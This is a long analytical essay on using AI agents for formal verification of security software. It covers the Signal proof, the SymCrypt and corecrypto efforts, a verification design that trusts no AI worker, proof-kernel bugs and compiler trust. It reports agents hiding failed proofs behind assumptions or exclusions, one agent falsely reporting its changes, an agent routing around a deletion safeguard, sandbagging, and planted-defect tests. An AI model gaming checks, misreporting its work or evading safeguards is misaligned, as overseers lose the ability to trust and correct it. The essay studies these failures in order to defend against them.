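The ratio understates how much people still have to trust. If the agents had written a proof twice as long, the ratio would have halved without making anyone safer. The number of lines a person has to read is a more useful measure. Here it is 26,000, about three times the length of the whole seL4 kernel. One reviewer would have had to read 1,300 lines every working day for the four weeks. A mistake in a single line can also weaken many theorems. For instance, if the definition of an attacker left out the ability to resend an old message, every theorem that used the definition would be about an attacker weaker than the real ones.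 People also have to trust the kernel, the physical processor, and the mathematical assumptions that the encryption's security depends on, none of which are included in the 26,000 lines.

Some of these lines are easier to trust than others. An engineer can test the description of the processor by running the same instructions on a real chip and comparing the results. People may also find mistakes when they use the description in later projects. The security specification can't be tested against a chip in this way, because its definition of "confidential" doesn't describe how any hardware behaves.

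ETV Bharat reports that agents also audited the finished work and marked about 1 per cent of the codebase for people to recheck. If "codebase" means the Lean code, that is around 65,000 lines, enough to include all the trusted lines. But the agents chose which lines to mark. That is a sensible way to direct reviewers' attention if the agents are honest, but an agent that had slipped in a weak definition would leave it unmarked. An ordinary program can remove this risk by listing every definition the final theorem depends on. Reviewers would then read the whole list and treat the agents' suggestions as an extra.

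### What the proof assumes or leaves out

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the verified program was a small one, built around libsignal to handle one-to-one sessions and messages, and that it covered only part of that library. The program was not the Signal app, and it was compiled for Linux, so the result does not automatically carry over to the versions on iPhones and Android phones. ETV Bharat's description of the proof as reaching "the exact code running on devices" is therefore too strong.

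The proof assumes that each of the program's low-level cryptographic components meets its contract, which is a statement of what the component does. This is a normal way to divide a large job, but someone still has to verify the components.

A proof that assumes a library works properly can succeed even if the library is flawed, as a dispute from early 2026 illustrates. Symbolic Software (2026) reported six vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from a formal-verification company that it calls CE Labs. It says the two worst were in hpke-rs, a library on which some of Signal's cryptographic code depends. One was the reuse of a nonce, a number that a program must never use twice with the same key. The other broke forward secrecy, the protection of old messages when a later key leaks. Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, though it also says that the company's chief executive merged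 its fixes.

The proof also doesn't cover most of a phone. Tom's Hardware points out that a proof of this kind probably wouldn't catch code added to the app to copy messages before encrypting them. People can also install the wrong app. *From Specs to Apps* (2026) cites a news report of photographs that showed a member of Trump's cabinet using a less secure imitation of Signal. It also cites Code Verify, a browser extension that partly addresses this problem by checking that the code a website delivers is authentic.

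A hostile AI that wanted to read messages would therefore do better to attack phones than to attack the encryption. The proof is still valuable, because a flaw in the protocol could expose every user at once and might leave no trace, whereas an attacker risks discovery with each phone it breaks into.

### The test with two old bugs

The project found no new vulnerabilities in the code it analysed, whereas the seL4 proof exposed many defects. This may be because experts had already examined Signal's code for years, but a specification too weak to exclude anything would have produced the same result.

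To tell these apart, DeepMind's team put two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago back into an isolated copy of the code. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* says that the system identified the flaws and showed that the code could not be verified. ETV Bharat is more exact, describing a machine-checked proof in each case that the buggy version was insecure. The difference matters if nobody trusts the agents, because an agent that fails to find a proof may be sandbagging, whereas anyone can check a proof of insecurity.

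<br>

So the specification excludes two mistakes that real programmers made, which is some evidence that it is useful, but two is a small sample. A specification that excluded only half of all such bugs would still exclude both of two random ones a quarter of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that it excludes at least four fifths, one would need to test it on 14 random bugs and find that it excludes them all. These two bugs were also not random, and they were public, so the people and models that wrote the specification could have known about them. In a stricter test, outsiders would plant a larger number of bugs of different kinds and keep them secret until the specification was final.

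### Microsoft's and Apple's cryptographic libraries

Microsoft has been verifying the kind of component that the Signal proof assumes. Its cryptographic library, SymCrypt, includes new Rust code for algorithms such as ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys and is designed to resist quantum computers, and SHA-3, which computes short fingerprints of data. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains the method. The team turns an algorithm's published standard into a formal specification in Lean, and a tool called Aeneas turns the Rust code into a Lean model. A proof then shows that the model meets the specification.

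AI agents wrote most of the proofs, as *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes. They produced about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed most of them. Their proofs were wordier than human ones, but the team used automation and strict instructions to keep them manageable, and only 14 exceeded 500 lines. The researchers say that Lean detects most of the agents' hallucinations and errors.

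Google has not disclosed what the Signal project cost, but the team puts the average cost of verification at a few dollars per line of Rust, with large differences between algorithms and models. At three dollars a line, verifying the 100 million lines discussed earlier would cost $300 million. This extrapolation is very optimistic because cryptographic code is compact and comes with unusually exact standards, but a government could afford even ten times that amount.

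Microsoft's proof is about the Rust code, so its users have to trust Aeneas and the compiler, whereas DeepMind's proof relies on neither. Microsoft's specification is easier to judge, because a reviewer can compare the published text of a standard with its Lean version step by step. But the proof shows only that the code follows the standard, so any weakness in the standard will also be in the code. DeepMind's team set out to prove that messages stay secret, which is closer to what users care about but much harder to specify. The two results can't simply be combined, because a proof about Microsoft's version of an algorithm doesn't apply to the version in Signal.

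Apple's *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* describes how the company verifies corecrypto, the library behind encryption, digital signatures and random numbers on its products. Apple says the library runs on more than 2.5 billion active devices and that a critical bug in it could compromise every app that depends on it. The company has been adding algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, and this new code has not yet had years of use to reveal its mistakes. Shared libraries like this are a good place to begin hardening because a single proof protects everyone who uses the library.

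### Who decides what to prove

The DeepMind researchers report that most of their effort went into specifications, as Kleppmann had predicted. They write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". With seL4, most of the effort went into the proofs.

An example shows how a specification can go wrong. Suppose we want a program that encrypts messages, and we start with the obvious requirement that decrypting an encrypted message returns the original. For every key *k* and message *m*:

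decrypt(*k*, encrypt(*k*, *m*)) = *m*

A program that "encrypts" each message by leaving it unchanged meets this requirement, and the proof is one line long. We can add requirements, but each attempt still allows another program that nobody wants.

| Requirement | Unwanted program that meets it |
|---|---|
| Decrypting returns the original message | Leaves every message unchanged |
| The encrypted text must also differ from the message | Adds a full stop, and removes it again to decrypt |
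| Without the key, nobody can tell which of two equally long messages was encrypted, if the key is random and secret | Encrypts properly, but gives every user the same key |

The last requirement is close to the definition that cryptographers use, which took them a long time to develop. It still doesn't make the program secure, because it assumes a random key and the program doesn't supply one. Lean would correctly accept a proof for each of the three programs, because each one meets its requirement.

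Attempting a proof exposes some bad specifications. If a specification requires something the code doesn't do, no proof exists, and somebody has to find out whether the code or the specification is wrong. The DeepMind team found that writing specifications against real code was also "a stress test for the literature" on the protocol. But attempting a proof only helps catch specifications that require too much, because one that requires too little makes the proof easier.

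June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof, have warned that specifications written by AI can create a false sense of security. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind seems to share the concern. He told *Wired* that he did not want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to "taking tests that are self-written". As a compromise, DeepMind uses AI to help draft the specifications and has experts review all of them.

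This is a real safeguard, but experts reviewing a draft are more likely to notice a false statement than a missing requirement. Before seeing the AI's draft, reviewers could list in plain English what the software must guarantee, and then check that the draft includes each item. For the most important properties, two groups could write specifications separately and use Lean to try to prove them equivalent. Wherever the proof failed, the groups would have a disagreement to discuss.

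Verification is much easier when everyone already agrees on what to prove, as an example from mathematics shows. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, over twice the length of the Signal proof, and the Lean FRO said after checking it that it had "full confidence" in the proof. There is no agreed statement of what it means for Signal to be secure, but mathematicians have agreed on what the Riemann Hypothesis states since the nineteenth century, and its formal statement takes only a few lines once the standard definitions are in place.

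Even so, Signal was a favourable case. Its protocol is publicly documented, and cryptographers have spent decades working out what confidentiality and authentication should mean. DeepMind's researchers hope to move on to systems such as medical devices and power grids, which have far less of this groundwork. To verify an insulin pump, for example, someone must first decide whether it should stop or continue when its glucose sensor fails. Either choice could harm a patient, and a proof checker will accept a program that correctly implements either one.

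## A verification system that trusts none of its AI workers

The agents in the Signal project wrote the proofs, but people had written the kernel that checked them. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had AI agents build the checkers as well. If this works, defenders can use untrusted AI for much more of the job, because the tools that check its work would no longer have to come from a few human experts. His November 2026 preprint is the most direct test so far of the circularity objection, though he is its only author and built the system it describes.

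### The agent that hid its failed proofs

The design responds to problems Philipp had met a few months before. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote cryptographic and network software in SPARK, a form of the programming language Ada made for verification. The tool GNATprove confirmed 49,280 claims about the code. In a single comparison, on one encryption method, the agents needed about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks to write and verify a comparable program. For most of the software, the proofs ruled out run-time errors such as overflows but did not show that the program computed the right result.

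When an agent could not prove some of the claims about its code, it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp added a rule against this to the agent's instructions. The agent stopped making such assumptions, but later excluded code from verification in many places instead. Leaving out the hard parts was an easy way to get the passing result it was working towards, so this need not have been malicious.

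A different error got through without any cheating. In a program for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, the agent swapped two of the inputs used to calculate the encryption keys. GNATprove accepted every claim because none of them covered the order of the inputs. The mistake appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, which other people had written.

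GNATprove also relies on large solvers, including z3, which Verus uses too. So even if the agent had been honest and the specification perfect, users would still have had to trust a solver with a history of soundness bugs.

### How the November system works

Philipp assumes that any agent may make mistakes or try to game its objective. He doesn't assume that an agent has an aim of its own, such as leaving a back door, but he wants the design to withstand "an adversary that is rewarded for a passing verdict". Such an adversary will weaken a specification if that makes the proof easier, but it has no particular reason to do unrewarded harm. The design may therefore work less well against a misaligned AI with long-term plans.

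A human decides what to build, and agents write every specification, proof and line of code. The human then checks that each specification matches what he intended, while other agents search it for counterexamples. After this review, the software environment freezes the specification so that the agents implementing it can't change it. An agent that finds the specification unworkable can only report the evidence. Before new work is added to the project, a separate agent rebuilds it from scratch and runs every check again, because the system disregards an agent's evidence about its own work.

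The system handles answers from three kinds of solver. SAT solvers deal with conditions on values that are true or false, as in Philipp's four-line example. SMT solvers such as z3 can also handle conditions on numbers and other data. Answer-set solvers take a list of rules and look for sets of facts that fit the rules. Researchers have used these solvers to search for attacks on security protocols.

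The system requires a certificate before it accepts a negative answer, such as that no attack exists or that no cheaper set of countermeasures would work. Neither z3 nor clingo, a widely used answer-set solver, produced the kind of certificate the system needed, so agents modified both. When the modified z3 can't justify a step, it leaves a marked hole in the certificate, and the checker refuses any conclusion that depends on the hole. The verdict is then "not certified", and the answer may be right or wrong.

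Most kinds of certificate have two checkers. Agents write the first in Isabelle, where they define what counts as a valid certificate and prove that the checker accepts nothing false. Isabelle's kernel checks this proof, and Isabelle then turns the definitions into a program. That program is slow, so other agents write a second checker in Rust and verify it with Verus. On the largest answer-set certificate, the Rust version was 30 to 45 times faster. When both run, a false certificate gets through only if both checkers accept it.

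The exception is fixed-width binary numbers and floating-point arithmetic, which only the Isabelle version checks. The two checkers are also not fully independent, because the agents who wrote the Rust code worked from the Isabelle definitions. A mistake in those definitions would probably end up in both.

Every product comes with a trust manifest, which lists everything the result depends on that nobody has proved, with a reason for each item. A program searches the code for unproved assumptions and raises an error if they differ from the manifest. The July agent's trick would have shown up here as an assumption missing from the list. Manifests would also be useful to buyers, because two products can both be "verified" while one depends on far more unproved assumptions than the other. But for now, nobody outside the agents' own environment signs these manifests, so a buyer has to trust that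 the list belongs to the program.

### Checking the solver beneath the checkers

Verus verifies the fast checkers, but it accepts z3's answers without checking them. Without a further step, the system would depend on the solver it was designed not to trust. So Philipp runs Verus on the checkers' code with the modified z3 and collects each query Verus sends to the solver, along with the certificate for the answer. The checkers then check those certificates.

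The fast checker helps confirm the proof of its own soundness, but the argument isn't circular, because it ultimately rests on Isabelle's kernel. Suppose the fast checker had a flaw that made it accept bad certificates. Verus could have missed the flaw because z3 gave a wrong answer, and the fast checker might then accept the bad certificate for that very answer. But the Isabelle checker must accept the certificate too, and that checker was proved sound without Verus or z3.

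A certificate shows that z3's answer to a query is correct, but Verus may have generated the wrong query. Verus translates a Rust program through two intermediate languages before producing a query for the solver. For the last of these translations, agents wrote a validator that independently derives the correct query and compares it with the one Verus sent. The system then certifies the exact query text that the validator approved.

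The earlier translations, which make up Verus's front end, remain trusted. Philipp knows of three bugs in the front end of the version he uses. Each one lets an ordinary program pass with a proof of something false, and his system would certify the result because z3's answer to the query it receives is correct. The bugs don't affect the checkers, since their code doesn't use the affected features and the Isabelle versions don't involve Verus. But an AI that knew about one of the bugs could exploit it in a mail server that it wrote in Rust and verified only with Verus, and the certificates would still be valid.

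### What the system certified

The system certified and validated all 3,726 questions that Verus generated about 20 Rust packages. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of the certificates, and the remaining 16, which involved binary numbers, went to the separate Isabelle checker. This took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as Verus itself took. Certification therefore about doubles the time it takes a developer to verify a program, but the finished program runs no slower.

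The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because 3,533 of the questions, or 95 per cent, come from three packages that are the system's own checkers. The other 17 packages are small examples, nine from a tutorial that Philipp had written and eight that an agent wrote to explore what Verus can do. Philipp acknowledges that the certificate format covers the code he built it for and that the score doesn't predict how it would fare on other people's programs.

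The answer-set results are a broader test, though they too come from the problems he used during development. Modified clingo was run 16,015 times, on about 3,400 problems under 100 settings. In 322 runs, it produced no certificate because the format did not support the settings. Of the remaining 15,693 runs, 15,662 produced certificates that both checkers accepted, and 31 produced no valid certificate. Each failure means only that a user can't rely on that answer.

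For true-or-false problems, the verified checker was as fast on a single thread as the fastest unverified one, and on eight threads it took 38 per cent of the time. These measurements are approximate because Philipp made them while the laptop was doing other work, but they are still evidence against the common assumption that verified programs have to be slow, which is one reason organisations give for avoiding verification.

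### Soundness bugs in other people's tools

Comparing these checkers with existing tools exposed soundness bugs in three widely used proof checkers and five solvers. For example, the proof checker drat-trim reads a number with a leading zero in base eight, so it takes "010" for 8 and can then find a contradiction in consistent conditions. The answer-set solver clasp, which is part of clingo, sometimes reported a solution as optimal when a better one existed. None of these bugs affects Philipp's own results, because his checkers reject the bad certificates and the programs he verified never trigger the faults in z3.

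One solver, Sundance, ignored commands that withdraw a condition, so it answered a different problem from the one the user had posed. It then issued a valid proof for that different problem, and Philipp's SAT checker correctly accepted the proof. No certificate could reveal this mistake by itself, so a checker has to read the user's original problem, as Philipp's SMT checkers do.

He reported most of the bugs on 18 November. Within three days, clasp's maintainers had fixed both bugs in clasp, and z3's maintainers had closed all three in z3, fixing two of them. The developers of another affected solver, Boolector, had already archived it, so its bug will probably never be fixed. Much old software that needs hardening is also no longer maintained.

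Proof kernels also have soundness bugs, and these bugs matter more because everything else depends on the kernel. If a kernel accepts a proof of one false statement, an author can usually turn it into a proof of any statement. On 22 July, Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's recommended procedure for checking possibly dishonest proofs would have caught an attempt to exploit it. Six days later, Lean fixed a worse bug that could defeat this procedure.

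Ramana Kumar, who discovered the second bug, used it to "refute" the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture holds that if one starts with any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it when it is even, or triples it and adds one when it is odd, the sequence always reaches 1. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Machine Logic, the blog of Isabelle developer Lawrence Paulson, reports that both Lean and Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs, accepted the false proof. Nanoda had an unrelated bug, and a single proof could exploit both bugs.

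In September, Lean's developers fixed three more bugs that made it possible to prove a falsehood, all found by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI using the company's internal models. Nanoda caught the exploits for one bug, accepted a false proof based on another, and did not contain the code responsible for the third. According to the release notes, these bugs require a deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly when a proof comes from an untrusted source. They are therefore a concern for a defender who accepts proofs from an untrusted AI, though most mathematicians can ignore them.

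It is somewhat reassuring that researchers and AI systems went looking for these bugs, reported them and got them fixed. They could do this because a kernel is small enough to attack thoroughly. A second checker also made cheating harder, though it did not always prevent it. But an attacker could use the same AI systems to look for bugs, and would not report the ones they found.

Philipp's system depends on Isabelle's kernel, and Isabelle has had such problems too. *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* provides a patch for Isabelle2014 and a proof of a falsehood that the unpatched version accepts. Paulson writes that he wouldn't rule out someone finding another serious bug tomorrow.

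### Four failed reviews

The translation validator needs a semantics, a precise account of what Verus's intermediate language means. Philipp put this semantics through six independent reviews before freezing it, and it failed four of them. The agents' own validator reported complete success every time. In the fourth round, a reviewer constructed a false claim that the system marked as both validated and certified. The fault involved two trusted components that should have agreed, and a permanent test now compares them. They have agreed on two million randomly generated or altered inputs.

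Philipp regards this episode as the strongest evidence for his design, because only an independent reviewer with a concrete counterexample found the hole. It is good evidence that an agent's report on its own work is worth little, but it is less reassuring about the frozen semantics, which had been wrong four times. Anyone can check a counterexample, like a certificate, without trusting the reviewer who found it. But when a reviewer finds nothing, people have to trust that the reviewer looked hard, which here would mean trusting models of one family to review each other's work.

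*AI4SLT* (2026), which formalises the theory of machine learning in Lean, reports a similar problem. Three of its formal statements were false, and all three survived several rounds of the AI reviewing its own work. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposed bigger and bigger changes to the proofs. Only a human, who constructed counterexamples, realised that the statements themselves were wrong. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and look at it again if the proof stays unfinished.

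### Planted defects

Philipp then attacked the system. He first instructed AI agents to deceive it, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. One changed some trusted code before it stopped, then claimed in its final report that it had created nothing. This shows why the system has to inspect the code and can't rely on the report, though it doesn't show that an agent would lie unprompted, because this one had orders to deceive.

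He switched to a fixed list of planted defects and ran each one through the system's real checks.

| Kind of defect | Planted | Accepted at first | Accepted after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 | No fix needed |
| Error in the translation for the solver | 39 | 0 | No fix needed |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden assumption in a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
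| Test that can't fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| False verdict from trusted output code | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, and the translation validator caught every translation error. But the ordinary programs that enforce the rules let through 14 of the 17 defects they were supposed to stop. Philipp traced the failures to five gaps. The agent that coordinated the work searched for every place that ran the validator and found a sixth gap, which was that no rule required anyone to run it. Three of the six gaps had a safeguard that covered too little, and the other three had none.

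He has closed all six gaps, but the final column of the table is weak evidence because he tested the fixes on the same defects he wrote them for. Two of the three defects in the last row were variants from an outside reviewer, and both got past his first fix. A new list of defects from someone who had not seen the fixes would be a better test.

The checkers have proofs that cover every possible certificate, but the enforcement tools are ordinary code that the same agents wrote, and people can only test them against tricks they know. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found the same weakness in the tools around Lean. In versions before 4.20.0, one command could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked in the usual way. An evaluation program that relied on that report would have counted the task as solved.

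That paper also warns about a Lean feature that speeds up proofs by running compiled code. Anyone who accepts such a proof trusts the whole compiler as well as the kernel, and known compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements. According to Philipp, some proofs for Microsoft's SymCrypt use this kind of shortcut, so part of that result depends on Lean's compiler. A trust manifest would show this dependence to anyone who uses the library.

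A more serious weakness is that the enforcement tools run under the same operating-system account as the agents they restrain. Philipp says the tools stop the attacks he tested but would not stop an agent that set out to disable them. The remedy is to put the tools out of the agents' reach, which he leaves to future work. An incident during the tests suggests that this shouldn't wait. When a safeguard blocked the coordinating agent from deleting some leftover work, the agent tried another method that the safeguard did not cover, and a separate permission system stopped it. Nobody had asked the agent to attack anything, but it treated the safeguard as an obstacle to a legitimate cleanup task.

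These gaps matter less to someone who receives the finished product than to the person running the project. The recipient can compare the specification with the copy that people reviewed, then rerun the proofs and checkers on a clean machine. This doesn't require trusting the process that produced them, although someone must still have read the right specification.

### Harm that the specification permits

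Philipp built no example of one kind of attack, because he could see from the specification that no mechanical check would stop it. The specification for his SAT checker requires that if the checker accepts a certificate, the conditions contradict each other. It doesn't require the checker to accept valid certificates. Verus would verify a checker that rejected valid certificates whenever a particular customer used it, or one that sent a copy of its input to somebody else, because both would meet the specification.

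Another of his experiments shows that the specifications allow some faulty code. He made 500 small automatic changes to verified code, of which 492 still compiled. Verification rejected 396 of these, about 80 per cent. Many of the 96 that passed were harmless, but 32 made a program reject more than it should have. An AI trying to make a checker fail at a chosen moment could do much better than these random changes.

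A checker that refuses valid certificates can do harm even if it never approves anything false. If a company can deploy a security patch only after the checker accepts its proof, whoever controls the refusals can hold up the patch. Copying the input is more obviously dangerous, because the input may describe the weaknesses of a customer's network.

This also limits how well proofs protect against attacks nobody has listed. For example, the proof that the service outputs only positive numbers doesn't rule out attacks that use a network connection the specification doesn't cover.

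Philipp says that only a review of the specification can close this gap. Requiring a second theorem, that the checker accepts every valid certificate, would rule out selective refusal. To guard against leaks, the specification could list everything the program may read or write and forbid the rest, and the operating system could run the checker without network access. Each remedy addresses a particular harm, which the person reviewing the specification has to think of first.

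### What people still have to trust

Philipp has made the trusted computing base much smaller but has not eliminated it. The middle column of the table lists what is left, and the right-hand column lists what Philipp has removed.

| Part of the system | Still trusted | No longer trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers | The program that prepares answer-set problems | z3 for certified answers, clasp, the SAT solver, all certificates |
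| Verus | Front end and standard library | Last translation step |
| Foundations | Isabelle's kernel and code generator, compilers | |
| Specifications | The Isabelle originals and their Verus copies | |
| Agents' work | Some input readers, the code that prints verdicts, enforcement tools | All other code, tests and reports |

The removals are worth having because z3 and clasp both had bugs that led to wrong answers, and a user of the certified system no longer needs to worry about them. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, while a human has to review about 5,100 lines of specifications.

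The last row is a problem for a system that claims to trust no AI worker. AI agents wrote the trusted input readers, the output code and the enforcement tools. Nobody has proved them correct, and Philipp says no human reviewed any of the generated code. By his counts, this code comes to about 9,800 lines, nearly twice as many as a human reviews, although some of it produces output that the checkers examine anyway. Most of the input readers have a second version for comparison, but the one for binary and floating-point numbers does not. The agents' original tests for that reader missed 15 of 18 deliberate errors, including three that could have led the system to certify something false. After agents added 101 tests, the suite caught all 18.

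So an untrusted AI could still do harm through this code, and premise 3 of the circularity objection still partly holds. The obvious remedy is for people to read the code. The code and the specifications total about 14,900 lines, fewer than the 26,000 that people have to trust in the Signal proof. A small team could read that much carefully, and would need to know less about formal proof than the people who review the specifications. If they did, and the enforcement tools were moved to a separate machine, most of what people still had to trust would be tools that people had written for other purposes, such as Isabelle and the compilers.

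Even then, some trust would still be necessary. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) identifies four things that must be right for a proof of safety to guarantee a safe system: the checker, the theory in which it works, the definitions of "safe", and the match between the program in the proof and the one people actually run. The proof itself does not establish any of these.

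The theory is the set of axioms and rules that a proof may use. It only has to be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Suppose the theory proved a program safe when it wasn't. Some input would then make the program do the forbidden thing after a finite number of steps. The theory is strong enough to prove the outcome of any finite run, so it would prove the program both safe and unsafe, which a consistent theory can't do.

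But Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger theory may be able to prove it, but people would then have to trust the stronger theory. They must therefore always trust some theory, whoever does the work. Of the four, defenders should worry about this one least, because mathematicians have relied on such theories for decades and a dishonest AI can't change them. It can, however, look for bugs in a checker or draft definitions that leave something out.

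Trusting a small proof-checking kernel is worthwhile if it means defenders no longer have to trust two large solvers with known bugs, even if the kernel turns out to have bugs of its own. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) concludes from Lean's soundness bugs that the whole approach fails, because anyone who trusts a checked proof must also trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath, so the "infinite regress remains unbroken". That description is correct, but it would justify giving up only if every item on the list were equally doubtful. Defenders already depend on compilers and operating systems for everything else they run, so the kernel is the only addition.

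The exchange improves with use, because people need to examine each version of the checkers only once and can then use it for any number of later projects. But a person has to read each new specification and notice what it leaves out. Philipp has so far applied the system mainly to its own tools, and using it for a hospital's records or a water company's controls would require a new specification each time.

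## Compilers built by other compilers, and the value of independence

Philipp still has to trust the compilers that turn his verified source code into running programs. Compilers raise a problem much like the circularity objection, and engineers have known about it since the 1970s. Building a compiler requires a compiler, usually an earlier version of the same one. Anyone who doubts the earlier version has reason to doubt everything it built, including its successor.

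Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) made the problem widely known. A corrupted compiler could add harmful code to the programs it builds, including new versions of itself. The harmful code would not have to appear in any source code, because each compiled version would pass it on to the next. Someone could read all the source code of the compiler, and of every program it builds, and find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He said he could have made the same point with other low-level software, or with processor microcode, where tampering would be even harder to detect.

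Taken literally, this rule excludes nearly all software, as well as all AI labour. The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software, but that doesn't help if the software was written by AI systems that nobody trusts. One corrupted compiler could also undermine the proofs of many programs, unless those proofs are about the compiled code, as they are for Signal.

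### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, explains why the obvious remedies fail. Compilers are too large and change too often for people to compare the compiled version with the source by hand. Rebuilding the compiler from source doesn't help if the compiler used to rebuild it is corrupted. Building the source with a second compiler and comparing the results also fails, because two uncorrupted compilers produce different instructions from the same source, and it is very hard to tell whether two different compiled programs do the same thing.

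Diverse double-compiling gets around this difficulty by compiling twice. Henry Spencer briefly described the idea in a 1998 post, and Wheeler worked it out in detail. Suppose A is the compiler people doubt, S is its published source code, and T is a second compiler from somewhere else.

| Build | Source | Compiler used | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | S | A | Identical to A |
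| Stage 1 | S | T | Behaves like A, but with different instructions |
| Stage 2 | S | The stage 1 result | Identical to A, bit for bit |

The preliminary check only shows that A can reproduce itself, which a corrupted compiler could also do. The check is still useful because if A fails it, the final comparison will be hard to interpret.

The second stage is needed because the stage 1 compiler can differ from A even if A really came from S. Suppose programs built by T double a number by adding it to itself, while S describes a compiler whose programs shift the number's binary digits instead. The stage 1 compiler contains additions because T built it, but it follows S, so the programs it builds contain shifts. When it builds S again, the result contains shifts, as A does if it came from S. If A contains something harmful that isn't in S, the stage 2 result will lack it and the two files will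 differ.

Anyone can check whether two files are identical, so outsiders can test a compiler after its release, and its users don't have to change how they work. Several groups can also repeat the test with different second compilers, so an attacker would have to corrupt all of those compilers.

The main assumption is that T doesn't share A's corruption. Wheeler calls T "trusted", but it can be slow, or even malicious if the malice doesn't affect its result in this test. So two compilers that nobody fully trusts can check each other, as long as they are not corrupted in the same way.

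T must also be able to compile S correctly, and the compilers must give the same output every time they receive the same input. If a compiler writes the build time into its output, the files will differ even if nobody has tampered with them. The computer that compares the files must be trustworthy too. A match only shows that A corresponds to S. If S contains a flaw, the stage 2 result will contain it too, so somebody still has to review or verify S.

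Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, formally proves that the method works under its assumptions. He also demonstrates it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large C compiler used in industry. Several early attempts with GCC failed unexpectedly, and he and a colleague had to find out why. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove sabotage.

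The method suits a defender who is worried about AI, because T can be old. If someone has kept an intact copy of a compiler from before capable AI existed, no AI can have put anything in it. An old compiler that can compile modern source code may be hard to find, but the defender could use an old one to build a chain of intermediate versions, each compiled by the one before, until one can compile the modern code.

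The bootstrappable-builds movement avoids the need for a second compiler. Its members start with a program small enough for a person to read in full, use it to build a slightly more capable tool, and repeat until they have a modern compiler. Everything after the first program is built from source code that people can inspect, so nothing can carry over from an old compiled version. People still have to read that source code and trust the hardware. A compiler built this way would also be a good choice for T.

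### A verified compiler ported by AI agents

Neither method shows that the compiler's source code is correct. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that it translates programs faithfully. The first verified version took about three person-years. In *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one expert directing many AI agents at once moved a recent version from the Rocq proof assistant to Lean in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages suggested how to solve a technical problem. The agents had the original definitions and proofs to follow, so this was much easier than verifying a new compiler.

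Lean's kernel checked all 4,908 proofs that the project required, and an audit found that they used only Lean's three standard axioms. The main theorem covers the part of the compiler that turns parsed C code into assembly, and it establishes that the assembly does only what the C program allows. But once a program does something that C leaves undefined, such as writing outside its own memory, the theorem no longer restricts what happens, so a verified compiler doesn't repair the memory errors in old C code.

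The kernel could not check whether the agents had translated the theorems correctly. In the first review, other agents found 1,091 statements that had been reduced to "True", which is trivial to prove. Earlier builds had missed this because they compiled only the project's top-level file. The translating and reviewing agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so copies of a model can catch each other's mistakes, at least when the mistake is obvious from a comparison with the original.

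Two subtler errors, both in the treatment of floating-point numbers, survived eleven broad rounds of review. One of them could turn a 1 into a 0 during a conversion. Agents discovered the errors only when they tried to prove the affected theorems and found counterexamples, which Lean checked. Review and repair used about 59 per cent of the recorded tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), more than twice as many as the main round of proofs. As with Signal, getting the statements right took more work than proving them.

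Wang and colleagues also compared the port with the original. They ran both compilers on about 18,800 programs and found that the two produced identical code after each of nine intermediate stages. To check that the comparison could detect errors, they planted some in the port, and it caught them all. But one of these errors showed up in only 27 of 180 programs, so a flaw designed to appear very rarely might go undetected.

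This comparison is strong evidence because people wrote the original over many years, and they are unlikely to have made the same mistakes as the agents. It can't reveal mistakes in the parts that the two compilers share, such as the program that reads C code. It also doesn't test the port's formal definition of C. If a rule in that definition classed too many programs as undefined, the main theorem would protect fewer programs, but none of the test results would change. A dishonest agent would probably do best to tamper with the definition. The only direct check on the definitions was the review by agents, and it was incomplete. In the final round, 25 of the 166 units had no accepted result, and the expert waived two further planned checks.

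People who use the port also have to trust an unverified program that connects the new code to the old, the unverified steps before and after the main translation, Lean's kernel, Lean's compiler, and the C compiler that processes its output. So an unverified C compiler builds the verified one, which is Thompson's problem again. A defender could build CompCert4Lean with two unrelated C compilers and check that both copies always give the same output. This would guard against a corrupted C compiler, but not against a fault in Lean's compiler, which would affect both copies.

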